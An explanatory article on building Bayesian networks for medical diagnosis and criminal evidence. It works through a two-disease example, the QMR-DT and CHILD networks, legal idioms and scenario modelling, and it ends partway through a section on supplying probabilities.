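# Using Bayesian networks to reason about a single patient or defendant

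## What a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and signs, with a small table of probabilities for each item in it. People use it to work out the probability of something uncertain, such as a disease, from what they have observed, such as a symptom or a blood test. The method took shape in artificial intelligence research in the 1980s, and medical diagnosis was one of its first uses. It has since spread widely, and *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2025) lists forensic science, accident investigation and energy systems among the applications. In a criminal case, the uncertain thing may be whether the defendant committed the act, and the observations are witness statements, fibres or DNA.

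### The table that nobody can fill

In principle, a hospital could calculate the probability of any disease in a new patient without a diagram if it had a table of every possible combination of diseases and findings, with the share of its patients who show each one. It would add up the shares in the rows that match her findings, then work out what fraction of that total comes from rows that include the disease.

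The list soon becomes too long, because every item that can be present or absent doubles its length. Ten items make 1,024 rows, twenty make more than a million, and thirty make more than a billion, most of which would have no patient in them. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, added that people do not seem to reason from such a list. They can quickly say how likely a complication is in a given disease, but they hesitate when asked for the probability of many things all being true together.

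The early diagnostic programs got round the problem with Bayes' theorem, which reverses a conditional probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The bar means "given", H is a hypothesis and E is evidence. In *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical review, H is "the patient has sepsis" and E is a raised lactate level. P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before considering this person's evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior probability, its value afterwards. Calculating P(H | E) from P(E | H) is useful because, as Cooper observed in the 1980s in *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming*, the medical literature is more likely to report how often a disease produces a finding than how often the finding means the disease.

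Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is how many times as probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

Bayes' theorem alone still requires a long list of probabilities, since a patient's evidence is usually a combination of findings and P(E | H) needs a number for each combination. The early programs therefore assumed that each patient has exactly one disease from a fixed set, and that findings occur independently within each disease, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), applied this "simple Bayes" to congenital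 heart disease, with 50 findings and 33 diagnoses, one of which was a normal heart. A grid of 33 rows by 50 columns, plus a prior for each row, replaced a list of up to 2^50 combinations per diagnosis. In 1972 F. T. de Dombal and colleagues used Bayes' rule on acute abdominal pain. The later commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* says their system used the patient's history and physical examination to compute the probabilities of seven diseases.

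Two signs of the same heart defect will occur together across a clinic's patients, because the defect causes both. Warner and colleagues' method requires only that, among patients who share a diagnosis, one sign does not help predict the other. This is an example of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Clubbed fingers did not meet this requirement because they occurred in the same patients as severe cyanosis (a blue tinge from lack of oxygen). Counting both would have meant counting one fact twice, so the team made clubbing part of the definition of severe cyanosis.

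Such repairs help only to a limited extent. Cooper judged that both assumptions are often invalid, and pointed out that patients with several diseases at once are exactly the complex cases in which a physician is most likely to seek a consultation. In the 1970s many researchers turned to systems of if-then rules with improvised scores for uncertainty. The best known, MYCIN, dealt with bacterial infections, and its scores broke the laws of probability. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) recalls that probability itself had a reputation for being "computationally infeasible".

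The probabilistic approach came back because there are many workable assumptions between treating all findings as independent and assuming nothing. An expert who cannot supply a million numbers can usually say which things depend directly on which others. Pearl turned those judgements into a graph that also organised the calculation, and *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988) gave an algorithm that is still the usual choice in practice.

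### The graph and its tables

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each node is a variable, meaning anything with a set of mutually exclusive states. For example, a disease is present or absent, a test is positive or negative, and an X-ray has one of five appearances. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing directly into it. Each node has a conditional probability table that lists the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node with no parents has only a prior probability for each state.

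From these small tables one can recover any row of the impossible list by multiplication:

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × P(x2 | parents of x2) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

To see why, we can put the variables in any order and apply the chain rule, a basic rule of probability: the probability of the whole combination is the probability of x1, times that of x2 given x1, times that of x3 given x1 and x2, and so on. This alone simplifies nothing, because the last factor still depends on every earlier variable. But Pearl defines a node's parents as the earlier variables that, once their values are fixed, make the node independent of all the other earlier ones. Each factor therefore reduces to the probability of a node given its parents.

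*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives the multiplication rule and the independence assumptions as equivalent definitions of a Bayesian network. The joint distribution factorises as above exactly when every variable is independent, given its parents, of all the nodes that cannot be reached from it along the arrows. The arrows that the builder leaves out therefore matter as much as those drawn, because they encode the independence assumptions. Simple Bayes is the special case with one disease node, an arrow from it to each finding, and no other arrows. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that its critics also called it "idiot's Bayes". If two findings depend on each other for a reason other than the disease, the builder adds an arrow or a node.

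A Bayesian network can require far fewer numbers than a full list of joint probabilities. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a network with 20 variables for newborn "blue" babies at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The full list would have more than a million rows even if each variable had only two states, but the network needed 230 numbers. The network also keeps probabilities consistent when they are somebody's opinion. Pearl notes that if an expert states a joint probability for each of the three pairs among three variables, the answers will normally contradict one another. This cannot happen when the expert estimates the probabilities of each node given its parents, however rough the estimates.

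### Three patterns of arrows

Three nodes in a row can be joined by arrows in three ways, and the effect of observing the middle node depends on which way they are joined.

In a chain, one thing leads to another, which leads to a third. In Cooper's example of overactive parathyroid glands, the hormone they release affects calcium in the blood, which affects calcium in the urine. A high hormone level makes high urinary calcium more probable. But if a blood test has already shown the level of calcium in the blood, the hormone level adds nothing to the prediction on this graph, because observing the middle of a chain blocks it.

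In a common-cause pattern, the arrows run outwards from the middle node. Blood calcium affects both urinary calcium and how alert the patient is, so drowsiness makes abnormal urinary calcium more probable, although neither causes the other. Here too, observing the middle node removes the connection, so once the physician knows the blood calcium, drowsiness is no longer a clue to the urine result.

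A common effect, with both arrows pointing inwards, works the opposite way. Suppose the police find a man's fingerprint on the window frame of a burgled house. He may have left it during the burglary, or a month earlier while cleaning the windows. Suppose also that, before the print was found, learning that he had cleaned the windows would not have changed the probability that he was the burglar. Once the print is found, the two possible causes become connected. Proof that he cleaned the windows lowers the probability that he was the burglar, and proof that he had never been near the house before the burglary raises it. Pearl adds that the causes also become connected if someone observes only a consequence of the common effect, such as a laboratory report of the print.

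Explaining away is the fall in one cause's probability when another cause of the same effect becomes more probable. This is common sense, but simple Bayes cannot represent two causes that may both be present.

The rule for longer paths follows from these patterns. In *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a path between two variables is active if every common effect along it is observed or has an observed descendant, and every other node along it is unobserved. If no active path joins the two variables, they are conditionally independent given the observations. A reader can check this from the graph alone, without knowing any probabilities.

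### What an arrow means

All the arrows so far have run from cause to effect, but the mathematics does not require this. In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, the graph of a Bayesian network "simply describes" which variables are conditionally independent of which. For example, one can draw an arrow from fever to thermometer reading, with a table of how often the thermometer errs, or from reading to fever, with a table of how often each reading goes with a fever. If the numbers come from the same population, the two networks give the same answer to every question about probability. The arrow from reading to fever is not causal, though, because heating the thermometer raises the reading without giving anyone a fever.

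Data alone often cannot settle the direction of an arrow either. The chain and the common cause imply the same conditional independence, so, as *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) explains, testing for it cannot tell them apart, however much passive observation of those three variables is available. The common effect implies a different pattern of independence.

Builders nearly always draw causes first, partly because the graph comes out simpler. Pearl imagines several independent coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. With the coins first, the graph has one arrow from each coin to the detector. With the detector first, every pair of coins also needs an arrow between them, because once the detector has gone off, a tail on one coin makes heads on the others more probable. Pearl reserved the name "causal network" for graphs whose builder takes the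 arrows as causes. The arrows don't have to be read that way to calculate how probable a disease is, given certain findings. But anyone who asks what produced the findings, or what would have happened without the disease, needs the causal reading and has to defend it.

### The two-disease example

A small invented example shows the whole calculation, with numbers chosen to make the sums easy to follow. Disease A is present in 1% of people and disease B in 10%, independently of each other. Either can cause a symptom, S. A test for disease A, called T, is positive in 80% of people with A and 5% of people without it. The graph has arrows from A to S, from B to S, and from A to T.

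The table for S needs four probabilities, one for each combination of A and B. A noisy-OR rule supplies them from fewer judgements. Under this rule each cause that is present can produce the effect independently, with its own probability, and the effect fails to appear only if every cause fails. Let A produce S with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. People without either disease sometimes have the symptom too, so the rule includes a leak, the probability that the effect arises from causes outside the model. Here it is 0.05. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (1994), in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, treat the leak as one more cause that is always switched on, and the example does the same:

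| Diseases present | Probability of S |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 − (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.962 |
| A only | 1 − (0.95 × 0.1) = 0.905 |
| B only | 1 − (0.95 × 0.4) = 0.62 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

With two causes the rule saves only one number, but with ten it would replace 1,024 numbers with eleven. It relies on an assumption that may be false, since two diseases can reinforce or mask each other. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, tried a version of the rule on a model of root disease in apple trees, where it cut the judgements needed for one symptom from 18 to five. The results differed from the expert's own figures by at most 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This is close enough for many purposes, though a difference of 0.15 is not negligible.

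Henrion also warns that an expert who puts the symptom at 90% "in people with A alone" has probably included the background causes already, so the formula must remove them before combining the diseases. If the example's inputs were read this way, the answers below would change slightly, from 7.9% and 54.2% to 8.0% and 53.4%.

Now the factorisation. The probability of any combination is P(A) × P(B) × P(S | A, B) × P(T | A). Multiplying each by ten million turns it into a head count:

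| Diseases present | People | With S | With S and a positive T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10,000 | 9,620 | 7,696 |
| A only | 90,000 | 81,450 | 65,160 |
| B only | 990,000 | 613,800 | 30,690 |
| Neither | 8,910,000 | 445,500 | 22,275 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,150,370 | 125,821 |

Of the 1,150,370 people with the symptom, 9,620 + 81,450 = 91,070 have A, so for a patient with the symptom, the posterior probability of A is 91,070 / 1,150,370, or 7.9%. For B it is (9,620 + 613,800) / 1,150,370, or 54.2%. B is more probable because it is ten times as common, even though A produces the symptom more reliably. The two figures do not add up to 100% because a few patients have both diseases and 38.7% have neither, possibilities that simple Bayes would have excluded.

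The test then comes back positive, which reduces each count of people with A to 80% of its size and each count without A to 5%, as shown in the last column. The probability of A is now (7,696 + 65,160) / 125,821, or 57.9%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and the odds of A before the test were 91,070 to 1,059,300, or 0.086. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.38, which is a probability of 57.9%.

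The probability of B has changed too, from 54.2% to (7,696 + 30,690) / 125,821, or 30.5%. The test has no direct link to B, and if we did not know whether the person had the symptom, the test result would leave B at 10%. But the symptom is a common effect of A and B, and observing it makes the path from the test through A and S to B active. As A becomes more probable as the source of the symptom, B is less needed to explain it.

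Finally, suppose another investigation shows that the patient has B. Only the rows with B remain, and the probability of A falls to 7,696 / (7,696 + 30,690), or 20.0%, which is still twenty times the prior. Had the investigation ruled B out, the probability would have risen to 65,160 / (65,160 + 22,275), or 74.5%. The probability falls when B is present because the symptom is then much weaker evidence for A, not because B protects against A. Among people with B, those who also have A are only about one and a half times as likely to show the symptom (0.962 against 0.62), so almost all the evidence for A now comes from the test. A positive test alone would put the probability of A at 13.9%.

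### From the population to the person

Every input to these sums describes a population, but the patient is a single person who either has A or does not. The 1% is the share of people who have A, and the 80% is the share of those people who test positive. The final 20.0% is also a share: it is the proportion of people with A among everyone in the table who has the symptom, a positive test and disease B.

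Warner and colleagues took the same step in 1961. They defined the probability of a disease by counting how often it would occur in a large random sample of patients, then presented their equation as a way to calculate the probability of each diagnosis "in any particular patient". They acknowledged that the counts depend on who is in the sample. One in ten of the patients referred to their laboratory had a normal heart, and they expected such figures to vary between populations. A physician who acts on 57.9% can order another test and revise the figure next week. A court that reaches a verdict on a defendant has much less room to revise it, and may have no obvious population to count. The arithmetic is sound in both settings, but it remains an open question when a figure that is true of a group gives good reason to believe or do something about one of its members.

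## Drawing the graph for a patient or a defendant

The builder of a network first lists the hypotheses, which are the diseases this patient might have or the acts the defendant may have committed. The builder then lists the findings that bear on them, including tests that nobody has done yet, and draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Finally, the builder checks every missing arrow, because each one is an assumption of independence.

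An expert can check the graph without any numbers. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues drew their network for "blue" babies, they asked the clinician whether knowing a node's parents made every other node, except its descendants, irrelevant to it. If the answer is no, the graph needs another arrow or another node.

The two-disease example has four nodes, and so six pairs, but only three arrows. Leaving out the other three arrows makes three assumptions. The first is that having disease A doesn't make disease B more or less likely, which would be false if smoking caused both. The second is that B doesn't affect the test result once we know whether the patient has A, which would be false if the test sometimes reacted to B by mistake. The third is that the symptom doesn't help predict the test result once we know which diseases the patient has, which would be false if people with severe A were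 more likely both to have the symptom and to test positive. In an invented example we can simply make these assumptions, but for real patients somebody has to check them. A network of 20 nodes has 190 pairs to check, so it helps to begin with a layout that has worked elsewhere.

### One disease or many

The simplest medical layout is the star of simple Bayes. Its single disease node has the possible diseases as its states, so the patient can have only one of them. This assumption is sometimes realistic. Pathfinder, a network for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, also makes it, and Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) consider it accurate there in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. Two lymph-node diseases that occur together are typically in different lymph nodes, or in different parts of one lymph node. But Spiegelhalter and colleagues call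 the first experiments using the star for congenital heart disease "disappointing".

Patients in internal medicine often have several diseases at once, so Shwe and colleagues gave each disease its own node with two states, present and absent. They built their network, QMR-DT, from INTERNIST-1, an experimental diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh that held a profile of each disease and its findings. QMR-DT has a layer of 534 diseases above a layer of 4,040 findings. An arrow runs from a disease to a finding wherever the INTERNIST-1 profile linked the two. The network has 40,740 arrows, or about 76 findings per disease and ten diseases per finding, which is less than 2% of the arrows that could join the two layers. No arrow joins two diseases or two findings. A noisy-OR rule with a leak fills in each finding's probability table.

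This layout reuses years of medical work, allows any combination of diseases, and makes its independence assumptions easy to see in the graph. Shwe and colleagues knew that several of these assumptions were false and published the counterexamples alongside the model.

### What a missing arrow does

In one counterexample, aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, greatly increases the probability of heart failure. QMR-DT has no arrow between the two diseases, so if a physician confirms the stenosis in a patient with no other findings, the probability of heart failure does not change. If the patient has a symptom that both diseases can cause, the stenosis explains the symptom away, and the probability of heart failure falls when it should rise.

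Sometimes the graph lacks a node it needs. Overactive parathyroid glands raise the level of calcium in the blood, and high calcium causes both muscle weakness and constipation. In a patient known to have the gland disease, constipation makes muscle weakness more probable, because it makes high calcium more probable. QMR-DT has no node for calcium, only an arrow from the disease to each symptom, so once the disease is known, constipation doesn't change the probability of muscle weakness in the graph.

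Leaving out the calcium node also distorts the diagnosis. Suppose that high calcium is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and that the symptoms depend on the disease only through calcium. Then no number of these symptoms can multiply the odds of the disease by more than ten, because at most they show that calcium is high. Without the calcium node, each new symptom multiplies the odds again, with no limit. Omitting the node also violates the noisy-OR rule's assumption that the two diseases act on the muscles independently, because myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells, weakens muscles by raising calcium too.

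A node can also have too few states. Cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, ranges from mild to severe, but in QMR-DT it is only present or absent. A blood test that shows slow clotting suggests a severe case, which makes a second sign, a reduced arterial supply to the liver, more probable. The network misses this when it already takes cirrhosis to be present, because it has no way to represent severity. Giving the node the states "absent", "mild" and "severe" repairs this without a new arrow, because once the state is known, the clotting test adds little information about the second sign.

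The last kind of error is an arrow that points the wrong way. In QMR-DT, a history of smoking is an effect of a heart attack, like chest pain or any other finding. Taken literally, the noisy-OR rule then implies that people smoke only because of a disease or the leak. The reversed arrow also removes a useful inference. If a patient has had a heart attack, learning that she has diabetes should make it less probable that she smokes, because the diabetes helps to explain the attack. But when the arrows run from the heart attack to both histories, the attack is their common cause, and once we know about it, learning of the diabetes doesn't change the probability that she smokes.

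The correct graph has three layers, with risk factors such as smoking at the top, diseases in the middle and findings at the bottom. Shwe and colleagues already treated age and sex as risk factors by making the prior probability of each disease depend on them. They planned to move the other histories to the top layer, add intermediate states such as calcium, and draw more arrows within the layers, starting with whichever errors harmed the diagnoses most. One reason not to draw every arrow at once is that each additional parent enlarges a table that somebody has to fill and makes the calculation harder.

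### Counting one result twice

The two-disease example shows how much error a missing arrow can cause. A patient with the symptom and one positive test has a 57.9% probability of disease A. Her physician orders the test again, and it is positive again. If the builder adds a second test node whose only connection is an arrow from A, the second result has the same likelihood ratio as the first, 16. The odds of A rise from 1.38 to 22.0, and the probability from 57.9% to 95.7%.

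This is correct only if the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the laboratory runs the same blood sample through the same machine, and whatever caused the first result causes it again. Then everyone who tests positive once will test positive again, whether or not they have the disease, so the second result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of A stays at 57.9%.

A real repeat test may fall anywhere between these two cases. If 80% of people with A test positive the second time, whatever their first result, and 50% of people whose first result was a false positive test positive again, the second likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The probability of A is then 68.8%. The physician has the same two results in all three cases, so she needs to know how the test fails to choose the right calculation.

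To put that knowledge in the graph, the builder can add a node for the source of the error, such as a substance in the blood that can make the test positive when A is absent, and draw arrows from it to both results. If nobody knows the source, the builder can instead draw an arrow from the first result to the second, as long as the table for the second result gives its probability after each outcome of the first.

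### From risk factor to telephone call

The network for blue babies, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues named CHILD, has the kind of intermediate nodes that QMR-DT lacks. Apart from the baby's age, its 20 nodes fall into five blocks, and the arrows run broadly down the list:

| Block | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk factors | Lack of oxygen at birth |
| Disease | One of six conditions |
| Disturbances that the disease causes | Low blood flow to the lungs |
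| Signs as the hospital's specialists would find them | Appearance of the chest X-ray |
| Signs as the referring doctor reports them | Description of the X-ray by telephone |

The graph has no arrow from the disease to the X-ray because the disease affects the X-ray only through two other nodes, the state of the lung tissue and how much blood flows through the lungs. Once we know those two, knowing the disease does not help predict what the X-ray looks like. This keeps us from counting two signs of the same disturbance as two independent signs of the disease.

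The last block is needed because the hospital has to make a preliminary diagnosis over the telephone, relying on a paediatrician who is not a heart specialist. Separate nodes for the sign and the report let the network allow for the paediatrician describing a good X-ray inaccurately. They also mean that if the baby arrives and a specialist reads the X-ray, the earlier description no longer matters.

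Spiegelhalter and colleagues had their expert draw the network in pieces, using a method developed by David Heckerman that begins with groups of diseases that are hard to tell apart. For each group, the clinician named the physiological features that distinguish the diseases, and then the signs that those features produce. This gave a small graph for each group, and overlaying these graphs produced the full network. The clinicians found it natural to think of an arrow as direct causation.

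The first version had an arrow from a node for how evenly the lack of oxygen was spread around the body to the oxygen level in the upper body. The team removed this arrow as unrealistic, and also found that the expert's own probabilities did not vary with the spread. They reversed the arrow between age and disease after discussing which babies get referred. One problem remained because lack of oxygen at birth can cause one of the six conditions but can result from the others. All six are states of a single node, so no single arrow is right for all of them. Separate disease nodes, as in QMR-DT, would let the arrow for each disease point the right way, but would make the network larger.

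CHILD suits a narrow problem whose physiology doctors understand well. Its middle nodes also help explain a diagnosis, since a clinician can see that the X-ray looks abnormal because too little blood is reaching the lungs. Building a network this detailed for 534 diseases would be an enormous job, so QMR-DT's cruder design is defensible.

### What the defendant is supposed to have done

A hospital can draw a network once and use it for every similar patient. Vlek, Prakken and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Crime Scenarios in a Bayesian Network*, argue that this is rarely possible in criminal cases. A doctor usually knows in advance which tests are relevant and what their results could be. In a criminal case, a bus that ran late on the morning of the crime may unexpectedly matter because the suspect's alibi depends on having caught it.

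Some disputes recur, such as the "Trojan horse defence", in which the accused blames malicious software for what investigators found on a computer. *Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* (2025) presents a network for such cases that an examiner can adapt to new circumstances. But a whole case usually needs its own graph.

The builder's first decision is what kind of statement the hypothesis should be. Forensic scientists distinguish four levels, which these examples, adapted from the online guide *Hierarchy of propositions*, illustrate:

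| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Sub-source | The DNA on the claimant's clothing came from the defendant |
| Source | The blood on the defendant's shoes came from the claimant |
| Activity | The defendant kicked the claimant |
| Offence | The defendant assaulted the claimant |

Evidence for one level may be weak evidence for the next. The claimant's blood could have reached the defendant's shoes while he was helping her. *Activity level propositions* points out that even if he did kick her, the kick may have been lawful. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, warns that confusing the levels can lead a court to the wrong verdict. It encourages experts to give opinions about activities when they have enough information. Questions of criminal liability belong to the court, so an expert may describe a wound but should not conclude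 that there was a "wounding" in the legal sense.

A graph with a separate node for each level shows the gaps between levels. Suppose DNA leaves no real doubt that the blood on the defendant's shoes is the claimant's. Suppose also that her blood had a 60% chance of getting on his shoes if he kicked her and a 30% chance if he only helped her. The blood then only doubles the odds that he kicked her rather than helped her, however strong the DNA match is.

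The wording of the nodes also matters. Vink (2025), in *Follow the trace*, a thesis on forensic networks, advises against naming a node "transfer of blood" when its parent is the kick. To fill in that node's table, the expert would have to give the probability of a transfer if there was no kick, which nobody can do without knowing what happened instead. If the node is "transfer of blood by the kick", that probability is zero, and other routes of transfer get their own nodes.

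*Building a Stronger Case* (van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues) adds a separate layer of legal facts for the offence level. Dutch law defines murder as the premeditated and intentional killing of another person, so the murder node is true only if the nodes for killing, intent and premeditation are all true. The arrows into the murder node express this definition, so they are not causal. This lets a network give a high probability that the defendant killed the victim but a low probability that he is guilty of murder, and the user can see which element is missing.

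### Building from idioms

Two people who model the same case from scratch may produce very different graphs. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) proposes a more systematic approach based on idioms, small reusable pieces of graph for patterns that recur in legal evidence. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) uses these idioms to model a Dutch murder trial, and the examples below come from that case.

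The most common is the evidence-accuracy idiom. The defendant said that he had been walking with his wife. His statement is one node, with two parents: whether he really was walking with her, and whether he is credible. Fenton and colleagues chose a table in which the statement has a likelihood ratio of 99 if he is credible and 1 if he is not:

| | He says so, if it is true | He says so, if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
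|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 99% | 1% | 99 |
| Not credible | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second row could hold any pair of equal probabilities, but the choice affects the result when the witness's credibility is uncertain. With 50%, a witness who has a 90% chance of being credible makes the statement with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941 if it is true and 0.059 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.941 / 0.059, or about 16, compared with 99 for a witness who is certainly credible. If the chance of being credible is 30%, the ratio is only 1.8.

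The idiom also helps prevent double counting if the builder gives each person one credibility node, rather than one per statement. Suppose the 90% witness gives the same account to the police and again in court. With separate credibility nodes, the two statements have a combined likelihood ratio of about 254. A shared node lowers the ratio to 36, because a witness who was unreliable the first time is then unreliable the second time too. Even 36 is too high if an honest witness would repeat an honest mistake, so the graph then also needs an arrow from the first statement to the second. Van Leeuwen and colleagues draw such an arrow for a witness who first placed the suspect at the scene and later denied having seen him there.

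"Credible" covers a witness's truthfulness, objectivity and competence. An honest witness may, for example, have been too far away to see properly. Fenton and colleagues accept that the three should ideally have separate nodes, but they combined them to keep the model simple.

The cause-consequence idiom links hypotheses into a chain. In the murder trial, whether the defendant owned a gun affects the probability that his gun was used in the killing, which in turn affects the probability that he threw it away at a pumping station. Each hypothesis has its own piece of evidence, which has its own credibility node.

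The opportunity and motive idiom usually appears only once, with arrows from both nodes to the hypothesis that the defendant is guilty. Fenton and colleagues treat both as necessary for guilt, and in this case they added physical capability. They also replaced opportunity with the number of people in the wood, since nobody disputed that the defendant was there. Van Leeuwen and colleagues object that opportunity and motive help to build a plausible story but are not legal facts. The definition of murder above mentions neither. A builder who makes motive strictly necessary therefore adds a condition that the law does not impose, and the network would assign zero probability of guilt to a killer who had no motive.

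The mutual-exclusivity idiom is for cases with a rival suspect. Separate nodes for "the defendant did it" and "the other man did it" are convenient because the defence and the prosecution each have their own chain of events and evidence, but nothing in the graph then prevents both from being true. The idiom adds a constraint node as a common effect of the two. This node is true only if exactly one of them is true, and the user sets it to true as an observation.

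In its simple form, a constraint that exactly one of two men committed the crime changes their prior probabilities before anyone has entered any evidence, an unwelcome side effect that Vink describes from work by Ronald Meester and Klaas Slooten. Suppose the defendant has a prior of 10% and the other man 90%. Without the constraint, the probability that only the defendant did it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that only the other man did it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The constraint excludes every other combination, so the defendant's probability falls from 10% to 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%.

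Fenton and colleagues use a modified constraint node to preserve the intended priors. Meester and Slooten regard such additions as technical devices that are either unnecessary or make the model arbitrary. When only a likelihood ratio is needed, Vink prefers to draw a separate network for each side's hypothesis, which avoids the problem. CHILD instead uses a single node with mutually exclusive states, though this makes it harder to show the two stories separately in the graph.

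The best argument for idioms is that they make legal networks quicker to build and easier to compare. The four people who built the Simonshaven model each drafted a graph alone before combining their work. They found that the drafts were reasonably consistent in variables and causal structure and differed mainly in the amount of detail. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team included the people who had devised the idioms. A better test would be to give the same case file to builders who had only read about the idioms.

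### Starting from the story

Idioms help the builder connect the variables, but not choose which ones to include. In *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives*, Vlek, Prakken and colleagues use the rival accounts of the crime to choose the variables. They collect these accounts, unfold each one into more detail, merge them into one network, and then attach the evidence.

Each scenario gets its own node, with arrows to all of its events. In a burglary example, the events include a man wanting to steal something, breaking into a house and taking some items. If the scenario is true, every event in it has probability 1, but if the scenario is false, an event may still have happened for another reason.

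The scenario node makes evidence for one event raise the probability of the others. Suppose the burglary story has a prior probability of 10%, and that if it is false, each event independently has a 20% chance of having happened anyway. Proof that the man broke in raises the probability of the story from 10% to 36%, and the probability that he took something from 28% to 49%. Similarly, most people who came home to a broken window would think it more likely that something had been stolen.

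The builder uses unfolding to decide how much detail to include. If a piece of evidence bears directly on an event, the builder leaves the event as it is. If there is evidence about how the event happened, or an investigator could find some, the builder divides the event into smaller ones. "He broke in" might become "he smashed a window", "he forced the door" or "he picked the lock", and the broken glass can then be linked to the smashed window. The man's motive for stealing may need no further detail.

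When merging the scenarios, the builder draws each shared event only once and adds a constraint node to scenarios that cannot both be true. The builder then adds the evidence, including the easily forgotten evidence that a scenario predicts but nobody has found. For example, if the prosecution's scenario implies that there should be glass on the defendant's clothes, finding none counts against it, but the graph can only take this into account if it has a node for the glass.

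Vlek and colleagues designed the method to reduce tunnel vision, by making the builder consider more than one account, and to keep a good story from displacing a true one. They used it to model part of a real Dutch murder case, which shows that the method can handle a complicated file, but not that it leads to better verdicts. A good story can still gain an unfair advantage through its prior probability, which is the scenario's plausibility before any evidence. In their 2013 paper, Vlek and colleagues say that this may be quite a subjective estimate by the judge or jury. They may therefore give a vivid account too high a prior. The method also relies on the police investigation to supply the scenarios, so the graph will not include the true account if nobody has proposed it.

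## Supplying the probabilities and choosing the population

After the graph is drawn, its probability tables still have to be filled in. For CHILD, the network for "blue" babies, Spiegelhalter and colleagues had to supply 114 probability distributions, one for each row of the tables, with an average of three states each. The probabilities in a distribution add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the others, and the network needed only 230 numbers.

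The probabilities can come from patient records, published studies, experts or, in the last few years, language models. Each source describes some population, so the builder also has to decide which population to compare this patient or defendant with.

### Records and published studies

The most direct method is to count patients. If a hospital's records include 200 people who have disease B but not disease A, and 124 of them have the symptom, the entry for that row is 62%. Rows for rarer combinations are harder to estimate. In the two-disease example, one person in 1,000 has both diseases, so a practice with 5,000 patients would have about five people to estimate from.

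Records also omit things that the graph includes. Spiegelhalter and colleagues had data on 168 babies, but generally for only ten of CHILD's 20 nodes, mainly the findings that doctors had reported by telephone and the final diagnosis. They had no data on the nodes in the middle of the graph, such as blood flow to the lungs.

A published study may include far more patients with a rare disease than any one hospital sees. But studies often report findings one at a time, and a node with several parents needs a probability for each combination of their values. In the example, 91.1% of all people with A have the symptom. This figure averages over people who also have B (96.2%) and people who don't (90.5%), so it isn't in the table for S. Copying it into the "A only" row would cause little error here, since B is uncommon. If most people with A also had B, doing so would attribute much of B's effect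 to A.

### Asking an expert

A clinician supplied the probabilities for CHILD. One table gives the probability of an enlarged left heart chamber in each of the six conditions, which the clinician put at 90% for a blocked valve to the lungs, 5% for one of the other conditions and 10% for the remaining four. Another table allows for reporting mistakes by assuming that the referring doctor would report the enlargement in 90% of the babies who had it and 5% of those who didn't.

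The clinician also gave a range around each estimate, such as 5% to 20% around a figure of 10%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that giving ranges made the task less threatening. They also recommend choosing an expert who is used to thinking about how often things happen.

The team then ran invented textbook cases through the network and changed the distributions that led to unreasonable answers, 13 of the 114 (11%). Such trials can reveal that probabilities which look sensible separately give a strange diagnosis together. But they test the network against the expert's idea of a typical case, so they can't detect an error in that idea.

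Larger networks need shortcuts for supplying the probabilities. Pathfinder, the lymph-node network, required more than 75,000 subjective probabilities. Its builders first asked which probabilities were equal, then asked for each shared value only once.

Clinicians can also badly misjudge the probability of common conditions. Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities* (2023) describes a comparison of the language model GPT-4 with 553 practitioners who had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. For bacteria in the urine without symptoms, the practitioners' estimates before the test were off by 32.2 percentage points on average, and the model's by 26.2.

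### Correcting the expert with counts

A builder can combine an expert's opinion with the records by using a Dirichlet prior, which represents the opinion as a number of imaginary past cases divided among the states of the node. The estimated probability of a state is its share of all the cases, imaginary and real. Each new patient adds one to the count for the state she turns out to have.

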